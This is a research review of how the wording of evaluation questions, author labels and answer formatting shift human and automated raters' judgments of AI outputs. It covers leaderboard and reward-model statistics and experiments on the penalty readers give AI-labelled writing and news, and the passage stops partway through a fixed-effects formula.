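# How the framing of evaluation questions shifts raters' judgments of AI outputs

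## How people and models are asked to judge AI answers

Companies and researchers who build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, evaluate the models' answers partly by asking for judgments. They show one answer, or two side by side, to a person (a rater) or another language model (an automated judge), and record a score or a choice. They use these judgments to rank models in public tables and to train models to give the kinds of answers raters liked. Asking "Which answer is more accurate?" can produce a different judgment of the same two answers than asking "Which answer would you rather receive?" Judgments can also change when the question asks for a rating on a scale instead of a choice, or lists the options in a different order. Question framing means how someone asks for a judgment, as distinct from the text being judged.

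Researchers worry about framing because a question can draw raters' attention away from an answer's substance, meaning what it says and whether that is correct, complete and relevant. Raters may instead focus on surface features they can see without checking anything, such as an author's name or a lot of bold type. A model could then rise in a ranking without its answers becoming more accurate.

### Ratings, comparisons and automated judges

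An absolute rating scores one answer on a fixed scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a simple case, a scale from 1 to 5, and many chat products collect a cruder version with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The scale can also use words. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) built a training set around Islamic ethical traditions, and their experts sorted existing models' answers into "great", "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

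In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Often the rater also says by how much, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Lambert notes that developers, in that work and elsewhere, still reduced the rating to a binary signal before training on it. The winning answer has only been judged better than the one shown beside it. If both are wrong, the less wrong one still goes into the data as "chosen".

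Training usually relies on comparisons, with ratings kept as extra information. One reason is an older finding, repeated in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), that comparisons vary less from rater to rater than scores do, though they still vary a good deal. This is plausible, since two people can agree that answer A is better than answer B without agreeing on what a score of 4 means.

Sencar and colleagues printed the full instructions for their final evaluation, which are a good example of a real annotation question. Each row of a spreadsheet held a user's question and two answers in random order. The assessor picked one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, tie, or both fail. The instructions listed six criteria in rough order of priority, from factual correctness to overall usefulness. Because the spreadsheet showed raw formatting marks, assessors also read this line: "Please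 evaluate the content of the response rather than its presentation." The instructions still left room for interpretation. On the same 150 prompts and pair of models, one assessor chose "both fail" 32% of the time, and the other two chose it about 6% and 5% of the time.

An automated judge gets its question as a written prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) contains one prompt for choosing between two answers and another for scoring a single answer from 1 to 10. Both list the same qualities to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but only the comparison prompt also includes instructions to disregard the answers' length, their order and the assistants' names. If the two prompts produced different winners, the cause might be the format or these extra instructions. The project's 16 human annotators had a somewhat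 different question to answer, because they had to pick the report that better met the information need as a whole.

### From votes to leaderboards and reward models

On Arena, a widely used public leaderboard, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. In *How It Works*, Arena tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote, and its official rankings count only votes cast before the names were shown.

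The site turns votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for paired contests. Each language model gets a number for its strength, β, and the chance that one beats another depends on the gap between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function converts any gap between two models' strengths into a probability that the first model wins. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a positive gap gives more. Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Operators then rescale the strengths to make them easier to read. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses a scale for Compar:IA, a French government arena, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning and a 100-point lead to a 64% chance.

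Training uses nearly the same mathematics. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as four steps. Raters rank outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developer then fits a reward model, a model that predicts preferences by giving any answer a score, and finally adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. For a prompt q and answers A and B, the reward model R satisfies

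P(A preferred to B) = logistic(R(q, A) − R(q, B))

A leaderboard gives each language model one number, while a reward model can score individual answers, including those no person has read. Whatever the raters responded to, intended or not, therefore also affects the scores of new answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the stored comparisons (the preference data), so they still depend on the raters.

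Neither formula contains a term for the question, so a vote for the answer that "fits your needs" and a vote for the more accurate answer would both enter as a 1 or a 0. The distinction between response options can also be lost. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let visitors choose "tie" or "both are bad" when neither answer won, then counted either choice as half a win for each model. That is reasonable for ranking, but nobody can tell from the final rating whether people found two models equally good or equally useless.

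### Telling, asking and repackaging

Experimenters have tried to shift ratings by telling the rater something (for instance, that a doctor wrote the answer), by asking the rater something (for instance, whether a doctor wrote it), or by changing the answer while keeping the rater's instructions the same. Discussions of the results often don't distinguish between these three methods.

An evaluation can bring up the source of an answer, meaning who or what produced it, through a label or a question. A source label is a statement about the source, true or false, and Arena keeps such labels out by hiding model names. A question about the source gives raters no such information, though it may start them thinking about authorship. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) used such a question without labels. Its 100 annotators compared AI answers with real posts from question-and-answer sites without being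 told which was which. For each pair, they said which answer looked more like the work of a real user of the platform and which one they would prefer to like or endorse. Because every annotator saw both questions on one page, and no group saw only the preference question, the design cannot show whether thinking about authorship changed anyone's preference.

The setting of a judgment is what raters are told about who is asking, why, and how the rating will be used. Coyne gives two wordings that differ in setting. Raters could be asked either whether an output is offensive or whether it is offensive enough that the system should not be able to produce it. The second wording tells raters that their answer may have consequences. It also raises the bar from "offensive" to "offensive enough", so either change could explain a difference in ratings. A cleaner experiment would keep the question the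 same and mention the consequence in a separate sentence.

Packaging is how an answer presents its substance, including its length, formatting, tone and confidence. For example, breaking a paragraph about tax law into bullet points with bold key terms changes only its packaging. Outside experiments, two answers rarely differ in packaging alone. A longer answer usually also contains more information, so finding that raters prefer longer answers does not show whether they prefer the length or the information.

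Applying evidence about one of these routes to another requires an argument. If raters mark an answer down after reading "written by AI", they are reacting to that information, but a question about authorship may not have the same effect. Similarly, if bold type raises ratings, this shows only that raters reward it under the question they were asked. Few experiments have changed only the question while people judged AI text, so it is important to know what each study varied.

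### A model in which the question sets the weights

A small extension of the formulas above keeps the three routes apart. Suppose a rater's choice depends on how far A exceeds B in substance and how far it exceeds B in packaging, and suppose the question determines how heavily each difference counts:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(w_s × difference in substance + w_p × difference in packaging)

Here w_s is the weight on substance and w_p the weight on packaging. In an invented pair of answers, A is better in substance by 1 and worse in packaging by 1. One question, perhaps about accuracy, produces weights of 1.0 on substance and 0.5 on packaging. The sum is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and raters choose A 62% of the time. Another question, perhaps about which answer is nicer to read, produces weights of 0.5 and 1.0. The sum is then −0.5, and raters choose A only 38% of the time, although neither text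 has changed. If every comparison between two language models looked like this one, the model that wrote A would lead by about 87 points on the leaderboard scale under the first question and trail by about 87 under the second.

In this model, changing the question changes the weights, while changing the packaging changes only the packaging difference. The simplest way to model a source label is as a constant bonus or penalty for the named author. This is probably too simple, because a rater who believes a machine wrote an answer may also check its facts more carefully, which would change w_s too.

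One pair of answers is not enough to work out the weights. The fall to 38% fits weights of 0.5 for substance and 1.0 for packaging, but it fits 1.0 and 1.5 equally well, and then raters care about substance as much as before. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs many pairs with different combinations of good and bad substance and packaging. Both weights can also grow together. At 2.0 and 1.0, raters choose A 73% of the time, although the balance between substance and packaging is the same as in the first case. A clearer question might increase both weights just by making raters more consistent.

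Analysts fit equations of this kind to real votes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has people compare two answers to their own past queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without, and say which they would prefer to receive. Headings and length had the two largest weights in the fitted model. With the other features held equal, an answer with one standard deviation more headings than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. The fit used only 291 clear-cut comparisons, so the exact figure is unreliable. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed 137,113 French votes and found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. The figure dropped to 11% when they added length and measures of language to the equation, because these features tend to occur together and the equation splits the association among them.

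Both analyses suggest that w_p is above zero under an ordinary preference question. Neither study varied the question, so they don't show whether changing it would change w_p. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) instead wrote the weights into the instructions. This is an unusually clear example of how whoever writes the question influences what counts. Crowd workers read that the preference to apply was 0.7071 for helpfulness and 0.7071 for verbosity, defined as a suitable length and level of detail, and then chose the answer that fitted it better. They are unlikely to have applied the weights that precisely.

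### When a shift is bias

A rater who is asked about fluency should give weight to fluency. If answer A is clumsy but correct and answer B is smooth but wrong, the rater should prefer B on fluency and A on accuracy, and this reversal is not an error. *PADMÉ* (2026) instructed raters of AI agents' conversations to judge a single named criterion and ignore everything else, even if that meant preferring a conversation in which the agent had failed its task.

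The error comes later, when somebody takes the answer rated more fluent to be the more correct one. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that inference. It cites Graham's reanalysis of human scores for summaries, which found almost no correlation between the quality of the language and how much of the original's meaning the summary covered. The two were not strictly independent, though, because high coverage required good language. A bad fluency score was therefore more informative about content than a good one.

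A shift in judgment is bias when what the assessor was asked to judge has not changed. For example, swapping the order of two answers should not change which one an assessor judges more accurate. Sencar's instruction is to judge content and not presentation, so an assessor who has read it and still lets bold type affect the verdict has departed from the question as written. On Arena, the same preference for bold type may be legitimate, because a well-organised answer can fit a reader's needs better.

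Evaluation questions often leave unclear what raters should judge. Coyne points to OpenAI's 2022 instructions, which required annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A conscientious annotator could take "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by the community's standards or by personal conviction. Careful annotators who choose different readings will disagree, and a slight rewording could move many of them from one reading to another. This shift would look like bias in the data, but a better explanation would be that the original question never specified which standard to apply.

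Leaderboard operators face the same issue when they adjust for style. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena, described a correction called style control, which adds style differences to the Bradley–Terry equation much as in the model above. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, a chat model trained by the chipmaker NVIDIA led the best model trained by AI agents by 1,182 points to 1,161 on the raw votes. After adjustment for length and formatting, the two were nearly level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

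The adjusted figure may not be the true one, because no visitor voted on equally styled answers, and the adjustment may remove real quality along with the effect of styling. A capable model may well organise its answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether removing the influence of formatting brought the French ranking closer to independent tests of capability, and found no evidence that it did. They advise publishing both rankings. That seems right, because the rankings measure different things, and readers can't tell from the votes alone which one should matter to them.

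### Psychological mechanisms

Psychologists have named several processes that could change a rating even when the content being rated stays the same. One is the framing effect, in which people judge the same facts differently because the description has changed, as when "right nine times in ten" sounds better than "wrong once in ten". Question framing is a broader term that covers every feature of how someone asks a question.

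In the halo effect, one favourable impression spreads to unrelated qualities. A rater who likes a tidy layout may come to believe that the facts are sounder too. This violates the weighting model's assumption that substance and packaging affect the judgment separately, because packaging changes how good the substance seems. A rater can also arrive at the same score by substituting an easy question for a hard one. For example, a rater who cannot check a legal claim may judge whether it sounds like something a lawyer would write, and report the result as a judgment of correctness. Unlike a rater under a halo, this rater has formed no view of the facts, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone which of the two happened.

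Anchoring is the tendency to give ratings close to a number one has just seen. If the form displays a previous rating of 8, new ratings tend to move towards 8. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, so some people will say yes to both "this answer is clear" and "this answer is confusing". Researchers can check for it by wording the same item both positively and negatively.

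Demand characteristics are cues that participants use to guess what a study is about, and they may then behave as they think the researcher expects. A question about whether a machine wrote the text is an obvious cue. Raters may conclude that the study is about prejudice against AI, and may score text they suspect is machine-written higher to appear fair, or lower because that seems to be the expected result.

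## Experiments that tell raters who wrote the text

Researchers have tested labels far more often than they have tested questions. In most label experiments, everyone reads the same text, and researchers randomly assign each reader to be told that an AI wrote it, that a person wrote it or, in some studies, nothing about the author. Since the groups read identical words, a reliable difference between their average ratings must come from the label. The design usually requires deceiving some readers, such as those told that a person wrote a chatbot's story.

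Comparisons between two texts need false labels for a further reason. Suppose raters see a human passage and an AI passage, both correctly labelled, and mostly pick the human one. They may have picked it for the label, or because it was better. If another group sees the same pair with the labels swapped, the human passage keeps whatever quality it had but loses the favourable label. A blind group sees no labels at all. The logistic function from the leaderboard formula can describe all of these groups:

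- no labels: P(AI passage chosen) = logistic(q)
- correct labels: P(AI passage chosen) = logistic(q − L)
- swapped labels: P(AI passage chosen) = logistic(q + L)

Here q is the advantage raters see in the AI passage, and L is the effect of the human label on their judgments. The results from the two labelled groups are enough to calculate both numbers, which can then be checked against the results from the blind group.

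### Choosing between two labelled texts

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. They then showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked which passage in each pair better matched a named style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time when they saw no labels, 47.8% when the passages were correctly labeled as human or AI, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

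Putting the two labelled results into the formula gives a q of 0.19 and an L of 0.28. With these values, a blind group should choose the AI passage 54.7% of the time, very close to the observed rate. A constant bonus for the human label therefore describes the averages well. On the leaderboard scale, correct labels lowered the AI passages' score by about 48 points.

One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the 13.7-point gap in human participants' choices between correct and swapped labels may reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 language models, which chose the AI passages 49.4% of the time blind, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones, a gap 2.5 times as large as the human one. The models still favoured the human label when the labels read only "AI-authored"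 and "Human-authored". No human participants saw those plainer labels, so nobody knows how much of their preference for the human label would remain without Queneau's name.

One of the 30 styles was the lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Anyone could check this rule, and GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose the AI version, but only 6 of 33 chose it when it was labeled as human-written. The human label did not help the AI text here and may have hurt it. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits the idea that raters rely less on a label when they can check the text itself.

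In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) used tasks closer to what people ask of a chatbot. They collected 16,200 judgments from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers compared a Wikipedia introduction with an AI rephrasing of it, a human summary of a news article with an AI one, or two persuasive texts on the same topic. Each task had its own question, such as which paragraph was more readable. The table shows how often raters chose the AI text, and the value of L calculated from the two labelled groups.

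| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 |
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 |
| Summarising (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 |
| Persuading (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 |

The crowd workers reacted to the labels more than twice as strongly as Queneau's readers did. This is surprising because readability and relevance seem more objective than literary style. One explanation is that two competent versions of an encyclopedia paragraph are hard to tell apart, so hurried workers used the labels as an easy way to choose. The texts also had no names other than "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", so workers could hardly overlook the labels.

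The blind group in this experiment guessed which text a person had written before giving a preference, while the labelled groups made no guess, so the blind group was not quite a neutral baseline. Comparing correct with swapped labels avoids this problem, since those groups did the same task, and L depends only on them.

### The penalty for AI-labelled creative writing

By far the largest set of experiments concerns poems and stories. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. They preregistered all 16, recording their plans before collecting the data. A typical participant read one short text by ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed either to the AI or to "a participant in a prior study". The participant then rated its quality, its creativity and their enjoyment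 of it from 1 to 7. Later experiments measured overall appeal instead.

The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, which would reduce a rating of 5.0 to about 4.7. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, gives the effect as 0.24 standard deviations and reports a significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. A randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who saw the AI label only about 57% of the time.

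Raj and colleagues spent most of the series trying to eliminate the penalty. They first varied the texts, switching between first and third person, poetry and prose, and human and nonhuman characters (animals, aliens or robots). Some of these changes seemed to help in one experiment but not in a later one. For example, stories about aliens had a smaller penalty for creativity and enjoyment, but the follow-up did not repeat the result. The researchers then tried to change readers' beliefs about AI. In an experiment with 1,526 participants, some first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, but the penalty stayed about the same.

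Three experiments also presented the AI as more human, with a name, a gender and a picture. This made the penalty larger in the first experiment, but two repeats, one with an even more human description, found no such effect. The first result alone is therefore weak evidence that humanlike machines put readers off.

Readers also rated stories lower when a person shared the credit with an AI. In the final experiment of *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories by human authors. Compared with readers who saw a human credited, those who saw an AI credited rated the stories' appeal 0.393 lower, and those who saw a person using an AI model credited rated it 0.390 lower. Because these stories had won prizes, the lower ratings also address a possible objection to the earlier experiments, that the AI label only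 hurt because ChatGPT's stories were weak. The experiments held the text constant, so they do not measure how good AI writing is, as Raj pointed out to Dolan (2026).

Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived authenticity. They asked readers how authentic the writing seemed, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on ratings came through those perceptions. In the pooled data, the label's total effect was −0.327, of which −0.292 came through perceived authenticity. The remaining −0.034 was too small to distinguish from zero.

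This explanation assumes that lower perceived authenticity makes readers enjoy a story less, but the researchers randomised the label, not the authenticity. Readers who enjoy a story less may also call it less authentic, by the same halo effect that makes a tidy answer seem more accurate. In some of the experiments, other measures also accounted for the penalty, including how much readers liked the author and how well the author seemed to understand feelings. All these measures may partly reflect one general impression. Authenticity has the most consistent support, since it accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. An experiment that changed perceived authenticity without mentioning AI would be better evidence that it is the cause.

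### News articles and science posts

Researchers who study news usually ask about credibility instead of enjoyment. Kim, Lee and Park's meta-analysis of 31 studies (41 effect sizes) in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* found that an AI label, compared with a human label, reduced the credibility of both the source and the message by a small but statistically significant amount. An earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments, Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small negative effect on credibility, but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news.

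Kim and colleagues tested whether the penalty depended on how value-laden the topic was, on participants' orientation towards the source, and on who had actually written the article. The first two showed trends in the expected direction, but only actual authorship made a significant difference, with a larger penalty when people had written the articles without AI. Perhaps AI-written news reads a little mechanically whatever the label, so labelling it as AI lowers its ratings less. But this compares different studies, and those that used human-written articles may also have differed in topic, date or participants.

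Most label experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may not resemble the public. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, avoided this by using a probability sample of 3,861 British adults drawn from postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, the page ended with a small "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The other half saw no label.

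The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in learning about basic income, but it did not measurably change their support for the policy or their general worry about online misinformation. The label's effect was the same whether the article argued for the policy or presented both sides. The penalty is therefore not limited to people who sign themselves up for surveys, although it is small among the wider public.

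In these studies the label lowers ratings. In an experiment in China, its effect depended on whether the text was accurate. Between March and May 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight short science posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 wrote all eight, of which four were accurate and four repeated known rumours about food and health. Each post appeared at random with or without a red line at the top warning that AI had generated it. The warning lowered credibility ratings for the accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised them for the false ones.

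A constant penalty for AI cannot produce this pattern. The gap between true and false posts narrowed, so in the weighting model the label reduced w_s, the weight on substance. The usual argument for such labels is that they make people check more carefully, which should raise w_s. The researchers suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which hurts a good explanation.

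A simpler possibility is that the warning made people unsure. Unsure raters tend to move towards the middle of a scale, and the researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Moving towards 3 would lower the ratings of the accurate posts and raise those of the false ones. Participants also knew beforehand that some posts were wrong, and they saw labelled and unlabelled posts one after another, which may have drawn more attention to the warning than it would get in an ordinary feed. The study used only eight posts on two topics, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a labelling policy on it.

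### Experiments that found no penalty

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write two stories of about 200 words. Each reader saw one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or without an author line. The researchers averaged ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, on a scale from 1 to 7. The means were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant.

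The labels did change how long readers thought the story took to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the story was credited to J. Taylor, 75 minutes for an unnamed author and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it. The AI label would therefore be expected to lower enjoyment by making readers think the story took less work, and there is slight evidence of this in the data. But the time estimates were not randomised, and people who enjoyed the story may have assumed that it took longer.

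The label's effect also depended on readers' attitudes to AI. Those who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was attributed to Claude, while enthusiasts were about equally willing under either label. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when some readers rate a story lower because of an AI label.

Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) reports a null result from a larger experiment on political persuasion, which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues ran with more than 1,500 Americans. Participants gave their views on one of four policies, such as paying college athletes, and then read an argument about it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

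The labels changed people's beliefs about who had written the message. Their support for the policy, judgments of the message's accuracy and intentions to share it did not differ significantly between the groups. The change in beliefs shows that people took in the labels, which makes this null result much more informative than one from a label that nobody noticed. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of the 300 recruits could not correctly recall what they had seen about the author, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis, as planned.

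### Why the results disagree

Low statistical power is enough to explain why Todasco and Cesare found no significant penalty for the AI label on short fiction. They had about 80 readers for each label. If the true penalty is 0.24 standard deviations, as in the pooled creative-writing experiments, a study of that size has only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant difference. Raising that chance to four in five would take roughly 270 readers per label. The observed difference between the human and AI labels was about 0.14 standard deviations in the usual direction, with a margin of error that included both zero and 0.24. Todasco and Cesare note that their study could detect medium effects but not small ones. Their result is good evidence against a large penalty but little evidence for or against a small one.

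The same explanation does not work for the policy messages, because that experiment had around 500 people per label and would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.24 standard deviations on policy support. A better explanation is that support for a policy is a different kind of outcome from a rating of a text. In a single sample, Wang and colleagues found that their label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but did not change support for basic income. A reader can give an article a lower rating and still be persuaded by it, or can ignore both the article and its label when deciding what to think about basic income.

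Martin Abel of Bowdoin College found a similar split with fiction. He gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, and measured how much money and work they would give up to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story but didn't change how long they spent reading or what they would pay, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. In one of the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers could also give up a ten-cent bonus for another sample of writing, and the label made no difference to that choice. This is awkward for a company that trains models on ratings, because the ratings it collects may not match how readers later behave.

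The type of outcome does not fully explain the difference between the studies, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy, where the British study had found a penalty, and found no significant effect. Statistical power may matter a little here after all. If accuracy ratings varied by about one point from person to person, an experiment with 500 people per label would detect a drop of 0.163 about three times in four and miss it about one time in four. The labels also differed. Gallegos's participants read about an "expert AI model", and the word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that "ChatGPT" aroused in Britain.

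How to interpret the effect of an AI label also depends on what the label is compared with. Raj and colleagues always compared it with a human label, so their 6.2% effect could be a penalty for AI, a bonus for a human author or some of each. Pairwise comparisons cannot separate these either, because each pair carries both labels. An unlabelled group helps. The British experiment had one, and it shows that an AI label can lower perceived accuracy without a human label beside it. In the short-fiction experiment, however, the unlabelled stories scored lowest, which might mean that readers like having any author at all, or might be noise. The choice of comparison does not fully explain why some studies found a penalty and others did not.

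Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a penalty for emotional first-person poems but no meaningful effect for short stories, which suggested that genre might explain when the penalty appears. They withdrew the paper in 2024 because newer data no longer fitted it, and their longer series found the penalty in stories too. For news, Park and Molla compared AI labels with a journalist's byline across several domains. The AI labels lowered credibility in every domain, but their effects on newsworthiness and readability varied.

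Genre has a clearer effect when people rate the writer instead of the text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the supposed writers of texts ranging from encyclopedia entries to letters of gratitude. Participants answered the same questions again after reading that AI had produced or edited some percentage of a text, and rated the writers as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, which makes sense because a thank-you letter is partly a sign that somebody made an effort. But repeating the same questions straight after a disclosure is also a strong hint to participants that their answers are supposed to change.

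Differences between samples are the hardest explanation to assess. The British study found a penalty in a randomly selected sample, so the penalty is not limited to people who sign themselves up for online panels. The researchers who studied Chinese science posts found a different pattern from the Western news studies, and they suspect that more favourable attitudes to AI in China played a part. But they had no Western comparison group, and their posts, label and design were also different. Within their sample, though, people with more negative attitudes to AI showed a larger penalty for accurate posts. Raj and colleagues, with many more participants, found no consistent difference by demographic group or familiarity with AI tools.

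Across these experiments, labelling a text as AI-written seems to lower its ratings slightly, and low statistical power and the choice of outcome measure explain most of the null results. The effect is much larger when crowd workers choose between two labelled texts, perhaps because a label can easily decide a close choice.

### Applying the results to evaluation questions

A source label does not change the question raters answer, so its effect does not show how a question about authorship would by itself affect their judgments. Two of the experiments, however, changed both the label and something about how raters were asked.

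In one experiment, Raj and colleagues told some of their 3,590 participants to evaluate a text for its artistry and the others to evaluate its objective quality and coherence. They expected the AI label to lower the text's appeal more when people judged it as art. The label lowered its appeal under both instructions, and the two penalties did not differ significantly. With that many participants, the experiment would probably have detected the penalty disappearing under one instruction, but it could have missed a reduction of a third. The comparison covers only the size of the penalty, so the instruction may still have affected the ratings themselves.

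In the other experiment, on British news, a random half of the participants read before the article that generative AI can write convincing text and that news producers increasingly use it, and then answered a question about how much they had heard of it. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the AI label more damaging, but it reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Perhaps people who had just thought about AI-written news became suspicious of the unlabelled article too, which would narrow the gap. Since the same participants received both the information and the question, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

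Whether a label effect counts as bias depends on what the raters had to judge. Zhu's workers judged which paragraph was more readable, and swapping two labels cannot change how readable a paragraph is, so the shift in their judgments was an error. But a reader may enjoy a poem about grief partly because somebody felt the grief, and will reasonably enjoy it less on learning that nobody did. Much of the penalty in creative writing could be of this kind. The same reasoning would not justify marking down a correct tax calculation because a machine did it.

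These experiments mostly used stories, poems and news rather than common chatbot requests such as tax calculations, bug fixes and medical explanations. Zhu's summaries and rephrasings are the most similar to those requests, and labels had a large effect on how raters judged them. The lipogram result suggests, on very weak evidence, that labels matter less when raters can check the answer. Most participants were also members of the public or crowd workers who read a text once, without the detailed guidelines and repeated practice that professional annotators have.

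Many evaluations of chatbots, including Arena's, also give raters no source label. Arena's visitors know that both answers come from AI, so a penalty for AI in general would affect both equally and cancel out in the comparison. A ranking would shift only if visitors guessed which company's model wrote each answer and favoured one company.

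## Experiments that ask raters who wrote the text

Raters who see no label can still guess who wrote an answer, and some evaluations ask them to. Being asked could lower their ratings if it made them look for signs of a machine. Raters could also decide that a person must have written an answer because they liked it. In both cases, answers that raters believe are machine-made get lower ratings.

### Reversing the order of the questions

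One way to separate the two is to randomise which question comes first. Chamberlain, Mullin and colleagues (2018) did this with pictures in *Putting the Art in Artificial*. They showed 65 people 60 artworks, half of them computer-generated. Thirty-four people, chosen at random, first classified every image as computer-generated or man-made, and then rated how attractive they found each one from 1 to 7. The other 31 rated all the images before being asked to classify any, so their ratings can stand in for those of people who are never asked about the source.

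The researchers expected people who classified first to give lower ratings to the images they had called computer-generated. They expected no such gap among people who rated first, who would presumably take everything for human work. Both groups showed the gap, and their average ratings hardly differed. The gap also followed what people believed about the source rather than the real source. Only 52.5% of the classifications were correct, and people liked the actual computer art about as much as the man-made art. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024) reports a sharper split with newer AI images. Participants gave lower ratings to images they believed were AI-made, yet liked the images that really were AI-made more than the human ones.

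People who rated first could not have been influenced by the question, because they had not yet seen it. Chamberlain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have liked an image and then assumed a human made it, or that something visible in the image, such as brushstrokes running in many directions, may have influenced both answers.

The sample was too small to show that asking makes no difference. With groups of 34 and 31, an experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations of people's average ratings. If asking about the source lowered those averages by 0.24 standard deviations, the same relative size as the label penalty for creative writing, the experiment would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting it.

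The experiment was a better test of the researchers' own prediction. Their published statistics imply an average gap of about 0.64 standard deviations. If the gap had existed in only one group, the experiment would have had about a three in four chance of detecting the difference between the groups. If the gap had been half as large in one group as in the other, that chance would have been only about one in four. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the source question does not create the gap, but poor evidence about whether the question makes it somewhat larger. The experiment also used pictures, and it took place before people had much experience of generative AI.

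### Favourite pictures and guessed authors

A much larger dataset comes from the AI Art Turing Test, which the blog *Astral Codex Ten* ran in late 2024. Readers judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-made, and then named their favourite. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the responses of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its source. Of these people, 76.6% judged their favourite to be human-made. Respondents who had chosen a different favourite judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time.

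That comparison could mislead, because some people call nearly everything human and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems by using fixed effects, which give every person and every picture a separate adjustment:

chance that person i calls picture j human = α_i + γ_j + β × (1 if j is i's favourite, otherwise 0)

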